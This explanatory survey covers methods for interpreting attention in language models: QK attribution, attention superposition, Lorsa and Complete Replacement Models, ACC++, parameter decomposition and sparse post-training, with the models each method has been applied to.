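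The evidence for addition is weaker because it consists of attention patterns and attributions, with no reported intervention. It also depends on what counts as computing the answer. The model apparently recognizes that 18 and 23 are five apart and checks whether the second number is 5, which is a kind of calculation but not the sum in the question. The model could also be computing that sum in a way hidden by the graph's error nodes.

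Independent work on smaller models supports the idea that checking and computing are separate. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, using short word problems that state a sum and then a final answer, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." In all four models they found "consistency heads", which attend strongly from the final answer to the stated sum when the digits agree. They also found heads that respond to disagreement.

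These consistency heads compare the two written numbers with each other, not with the true sum. When both numbers were wrong in the same way, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the smallest general-purpose model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, classified only about 12% of prompt pairs correctly, even though it could complete every one of the sums itself. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the correct sum became readable from the residual stream only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had done the check. Copying activity from the higher layers into an early layer let the model catch most of these errors. The consistency heads do a narrower job than the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which relate a color to a fruit, so the two studies agree more on the separation than on the mechanism.

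### From one prompt to many

Kamath and colleagues name each head after its role on the prompt under study, but they do not generally expect that to be its only role. Researchers can check for other roles with HeadVis, an interface that Luger and colleagues built. It shows a head's attention patterns across a broad dataset, along with measures such as how often the head performs literal induction. It also divides a head's output into pairs of features, one at the attended token and one at the query position. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability data, hosts HeadVis pages for heads in open models.

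QK attribution explained induction well. In one head of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the end of "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream" earlier in a poem. The leading feature pair matches an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as a literal induction head would. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, match antonyms, or match kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". These findings make the broad "name of aunt/uncle" match on the "Aunt Sally" prompt seem less peculiar to that prompt.

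Another head has three unrelated functions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. In that task, this early head attends from each line break to the previous one and helps compute the line's width. HeadVis showed that it also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The three behaviors formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs.

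The years also show a limit of QK attribution. When Luger and colleagues tried one year after another in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. On individual examples, the attributions had paired a feature for the three-digit ending with a feature for the token "1", which suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999, as did the attention patterns. Each attribution correctly divided up the score for one example, but none gave a rule that predicted the score for the next.

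The answer-selection head does more than select answers. None of its strongest examples in the dataset are multiple-choice questions. They include a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. In both, as in multiple choice, the head attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it when the model is about to produce something matching that mark. Different features are active in each case, and some are almost unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is a single general behavior, but they are not fully convinced, partly because they don't have a description precise enough to test against every example.

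Luger and colleagues understood a third head well on artificial sentences but only partly on ordinary text. The head attends mostly between places, people and teams, and it seems to favor the item that does not belong. For example, from "Madrid" it attends to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. They wrote 185 sentences claiming that five cities are all in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city.

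The head's weights explain this preference. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have somewhat similar representations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction, 0 no alignment, and −1 opposite directions). After the head's query and key projections, the average is −0.47, while for foreign cities it is close to zero. The head therefore suppresses attention between a country and its own cities. However, some examples in the dataset are not about places, and others involve only places from the same region.

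In one puzzling example, from a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The strongest interaction in the QK attributions paired a "Zambian" feature active on "a" with an Ivory Coast feature on "Ivory". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. These results fit the idea that the head suppresses attention when the countries match, but they also mean that a mismatch alone does not account for most of the original 0.87.

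The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, so Luger and colleagues looked for the source of the feature. They found an earlier head that attends from "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and writes the "Zambian" features that the later head reads. The attributions for the later head identified the decisive feature, but explaining how it got there required a separate investigation of the earlier head.

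## Can attention be broken into better units than heads?

QK attribution explains the scores of one head at a time, which works best if each head has one interpretable function. For MLP layers, researchers stopped using single neurons as the unit of analysis and trained transcoders, whose features are usually easier to interpret. Luger and colleagues want an equivalent for attention, a large set of "attentional features" that together reproduce an attention layer. Each feature would have one meaning, and few would be active at once. They expect such a feature to look roughly like an attention head.

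Researchers list four obstacles to breaking attention into better units than heads. They don't yet know what attentional features look like in general. A single head can be polysemantic, meaning it does several unrelated jobs. Several heads may also share one job, a hypothesis called attention superposition. Some jobs may involve too many directions to describe briefly, even when a method has found the right unit.

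### Why a head may be the wrong unit

The Claude 3.5 Haiku head that connects line breaks, the pieces of long words and the two halves of a year is clearly polysemantic. Luger and colleagues suspect that a good decomposition would split it into three features. They also point out that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without any superposition. A neuron writes to the residual stream along a single direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write along many directions, so it can put information about years in one and line width in another, and later layers can read either without help from other heads.

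This kind of polysemanticity probably does limited harm to QK attribution. An attribution covers one prompt, where the features behind a head's other jobs are usually inactive. Superposition is a bigger problem. Suppose an attention layer reads a feature with direction f and writes along an output direction g. Adding up the heads gives an effective attention pattern for that transfer:

P(i, j) = Σₕ (gᵀ W_OVʰ f) Aₕ(i, j)

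In an invented example, one head splits its attention equally between tokens X and Y, and another between Y and Z. If the factors in parentheses are 1 and −1, the effective pattern is 0.5 on X, 0 on Y and −0.5 on Z. If Z lacks feature f, the layer transfers f only from X. Neither head attends only to X, and a perfect explanation of the first head's scores would not show why the layer doesn't transfer f from Y. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that individual heads' patterns can mislead in such cases, because the same heads are also computing other things.

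High rank is another difficulty. A rank-1 QK circuit compares one direction in the query with one direction in the key, and a rank-1 OV circuit reads one direction and writes another. An induction head that can match and copy almost any token needs many directions in both circuits, even though it has a single job, which is to repeat what followed the current token last time. Luger and colleagues think the answer-selection head may be another example, because its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud when plotted, instead of separate clusters. They hope that most attentional features have a rank of about 2 to 6, since researchers have interpreted features in that range before, but some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions.

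Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural division between narrow features that move one piece of information and broad features that move many. They grouped features that relied on the same heads and found that group sizes ranged smoothly from small to large. If that is right, no single rank will suit every feature.

### How strong is the evidence for superposition?

Jermyn and colleagues based much of their case on multi-token transcoders, which are sparse networks that replace an attention layer. Each feature has an encoder that reads the residual stream at the key position, a set of weights that mixes the attention patterns of the layer's heads, and a decoder that writes at the query position. The amount of feature m that arrives at position i is

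zₘ(i) = Σⱼ [Σₕ cₘₕ Aₕ(i, j)] aₘ(j)

where aₘ(j) is the encoder's activation at position j and cₘₕ is the learned weight for head h. The weights may be negative, and an extra pattern lets a feature stay at its own position.

Many multi-token transcoder features were easy to interpret. One attends to surprising tokens, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. But the transcoders take their attention patterns Aₕ from the original model, so they can show which combination of heads moves a feature but not why any of those heads attends where it does.

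To test for superposition, the team trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers called this a "moderate update" towards superposition. They found stronger evidence of sharing across layers. A single SAE trained on two layers' value vectors (the information that heads read from each token) needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs. Overall, the researchers became more confident that superposition occurs across both heads and layers.

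In May 2026, however, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected superposition but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Jermyn is an author of both papers. The two statements are compatible because the 2025 comparison is a statistic about a whole dictionary, while a confirmed example would be one specific behavior that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several heads are viewed together.

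He et al. report that about 25% of their learned units are spread over several attention heads. This figure doesn't show how many of those heads would be unreadable alone, because redundant heads could also produce it. If two induction heads both help copy a name, a feature limited to one head can capture only part of the transfer, even though each head makes sense by itself. He et al. found a case like this in Pythia-160M, a small open model, where one unit performs induction for the word "you" and draws almost equally on two induction heads. Luger et al. likewise don't count the heads that cooperate to break lines in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because each one is interpretable individually.

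Researchers have built toy models that fit five attention units into two heads, which proves that superposition is possible. But Luger and colleagues say it isn't clear that these models capture something that happens in real heads.

### Learning new attention patterns

A replacement layer can explain attention only if it computes its own attention patterns. Jermyn and colleagues first tried this with an "attention replacement layer", a wide layer of many simple heads trained to imitate the original attention layer. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and the team could not fix the training problems.

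He and colleagues took a similar approach in April 2025 with Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. It replaces an attention layer with thousands of small units and trains them to reproduce the layer's output. Each unit reads a single direction vₘ from the residual stream, writes along a single direction, and has an activation of

zₘ(i) = Σⱼ Aₘ(i, j) vₘᵀ x(j)

The pattern Aₘ comes from a new QK circuit that Lorsa learns. At each position, only the units with the largest activations contribute to the output. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads in each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads in each layer, with 128 active per token.

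The units include finer versions of known heads and some less familiar ones. On the prompt "36+62=", Llama-3.1-8B's replacement uses three units to fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to final digits of 4, 5 or 6, and one to final digits of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. In automated tests on Pythia-160M, Lorsa units were about as interpretable as SAE features. They scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

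The QK circuits are more complex than the outputs. He and colleagues wanted them to have few dimensions too, but performance dropped significantly when they reduced the number. They kept the original head size and saved parameters by making groups of units share a QK circuit. The 6,000 units in a Pythia layer share 96 QK circuits, each with 64 dimensions. Some groups have no clear common theme, which makes it doubtful that each unit can be understood independently.

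Luger and colleagues object that limiting each unit to a single output direction also splits up behaviors that belong together. An OV circuit that copies many different tokens has a high rank, so Lorsa needs many units to represent it. The published examples fit this objection, with separate induction units for "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian text. These might be separate mechanisms in the original model, but they might equally be parts of a single mechanism. Multi-token transcoders and SAEs trained on attention outputs have the same limitation.

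Unlike multi-token transcoders, Lorsa could match a layer's output while attending for different reasons, because its QK circuits are not simply copies of the original ones. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes the same risk for any dictionary that imitates a computation. The imitation can have low error on ordinary text but use a different mechanism, which may behave differently on unusual inputs. The note adds that replacing only one step at a time limits how far the mechanisms can diverge.

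### Graphs with attention inside

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team behind Lorsa, later used it to extend attribution graphs. The original graphs replace only the MLP layers. A Complete Replacement Model replaces the MLP layers with transcoders and the attention layers with Lorsa. According to the release notes for *Llamascopium*, the team's software for training sparse dictionaries, the first Complete Replacement Models date from 12 February 2026, when the team released *Bridging the Attention Gap*.

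Anyone can now generate these graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced this on Neuronpedia in April in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, using the "Dallas" prompt as an illustration. Circles represent transcoder features and triangles represent Lorsa units. When a user selects a triangle, the page shows which earlier tokens contributed to the unit's activation and ranks the features that made it attend to them, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. One ranking lists pairs of query-side and key-side features, and another gives each feature's total contribution across all its partners.

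This puts an explanation of where each unit attends next to the graph, where attention steps have their own nodes. Kamath and colleagues instead had to work out which of the original heads carried each edge before they could explain it. But the Neuronpedia rankings explain the attention of Lorsa units, and they explain Qwen3-1.7B's attention only to the extent that Lorsa's QK circuits work the same way as the model's own. One way to check would be to steer the listed features inside the original model's QK circuits.

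### Reading directions from the weights

ACC++, the method of Franco and colleagues, needs no trained dictionary and no replacement model. It starts from the singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple products:

W_QK = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

The attention score then becomes

s(i, j) = Σₖ σₖ (x(i)ᵀ uₖ)(vₖᵀ x(j))

Each query direction uₖ interacts with exactly one key direction vₖ. QK diagonalization was an attempt to learn such one-to-one pairs, which linear algebra provides exactly. The directions are not guaranteed to be interpretable, but earlier work found that singular directions often line up with meaningful features.

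ACC++ uses these directions to split the output of each earlier component into pieces called "signals". It then removes signals until the attention weight falls below a threshold. If a removed signal came from an earlier head, the method repeats the procedure on that head. This produces a graph for one prompt, traced from a single run of the model.

Rotary position embeddings complicate the decomposition. They rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on token position, so the effective QK matrix changes with the distance between two tokens. Franco and colleagues move the rotation out of the matrix by first transforming the residual streams. Under mild assumptions about the matrices, one QK matrix per head then gives the correct score at every distance.

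On the name-completion task, ACC++ reduced the average graph from the earlier version's 688 nodes to 87 in Gemma-2 2B, from 205 to 85 in GPT-2 Small, and from 123 to 76 in Pythia-160M. Most signals used only one singular direction. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of signals passed the automated interpretability test, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The low share in Gemma-2 2B matters because it is by far the largest of the three models, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

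The graphs also show why the same head can need different explanations on different prompts, a difference hidden by a label such as "name-mover head". In GPT-2 Small, a late head copies the correct name whether it comes first or second in the opening pair. When it comes second, as "Kelly" does in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads tag it with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the final token, and this match causes the late head to attend to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, the late head relies on more general signals about sentence structure.

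ACC++ stops when it reaches an MLP layer. It can identify that an MLP wrote the signal that attracted attention, but not what caused the MLP to write it. Transcoder graphs are good at that step, so the two approaches could complement each other. The threshold is also a heuristic, and Franco and colleagues describe their automated interpretations as suggestive rather than conclusive.

The method of contrastive covariances also works without a dictionary, but the researcher must first choose a feature. The method compares how queries and keys vary together when they match on that feature and when they don't, and uses the difference to locate the directions that encode the feature. It suits a researcher who already suspects a cause, while ACC++ is better suited to finding one.

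### Splitting the weights themselves

Another line of work divides the model's weights instead of its activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces. They train the pieces so that only a few are necessary on any input. The model must keep working when any combination of the unnecessary pieces is removed, including those an adversary chooses to do the most damage. This requirement is meant to prevent the kind of false mechanism that can arise in a trained replacement.

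The pieces belong to a whole layer, so they can extend across heads, and most do. An attention score becomes a sum over pairs of query pieces and key pieces, much as in QK attribution. One layer of the small model studied has 15 active query pieces and 48 active key pieces, so each head has only 720 possible pairs. For example, one query piece responds to verbs such as "is", one key piece responds to "it", and together they detect phrases such as "it is".

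The method also shows how position affects attention, which a list of feature pairs does not. Two pieces that are active on nearly every token interact strongly when the tokens are close together, and weakly or negatively when they are far apart. This interaction occurs in several heads and appears to produce much of the layer's attention to recent tokens.

This is good evidence that heads share a job, but it falls short of Luger and colleagues' standard for the missing example of attention superposition, because one head in the layer is a recognizable previous-token head by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term for layers that perform more computations than the number of heads those computations are spread over, and say this might not happen in general.

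In September 2026, *Weights Read and Write Features* applied another form of parameter decomposition to the name-completion task. One head attends from the second "John" in a sentence to the first. A component active mainly on "John" tokens contributed most to this attention, and removing it significantly reduced the attention.

### Making the model simpler

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* changes a model to make its attention easier to explain. The method adds a gate to every possible connection between a query position and a key position, and penalizes open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss close to its original value. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections, and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44%. Loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo.

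Attribution graphs became much easier to analyze. On average, accounting for 90% of the attribution behind an edge in GPT-2 took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. Dividing up a graph's edges took several minutes instead of several hours. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the researchers could trace the few remaining query-key pairs back to features. "Opposite" and "large" features mainly shaped the keys, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku, "opposite" features acted on the query side of the heads that found the word to reverse.

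These explanations apply to the retrained model, and training may have replaced the original mechanism with a simpler one that gives similar outputs. That would be fine for a developer who planned to deploy the sparse model, but the method is therefore only weak evidence of why the original model attended where it did.

### Which models have these methods reached?

| Method | Whose attention it explains | Models studied |
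|---|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoders | none (reuses the original patterns) | an 18-layer research model |
| Lorsa | the trained replacement's | Pythia-160M, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Complete Replacement Models on Neuronpedia | the trained replacement's | Qwen3-1.7B |
| ACC++ | the original model's | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M, mGPT, Gemma-2 2B |
| Parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues | the original model's | a four-layer model with 67 million parameters |
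| Sparse post-training | the retrained model's | GPT-2, OLMo-7B |

None of these is a frontier model, and the methods that work on the original model's own attention have been tried only on the smaller ones. Researchers have applied QK attribution to a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but that model dates from 2024. Circuit Tracer, the standard tool for attribution graphs, still holds the model's attention patterns fixed, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026).
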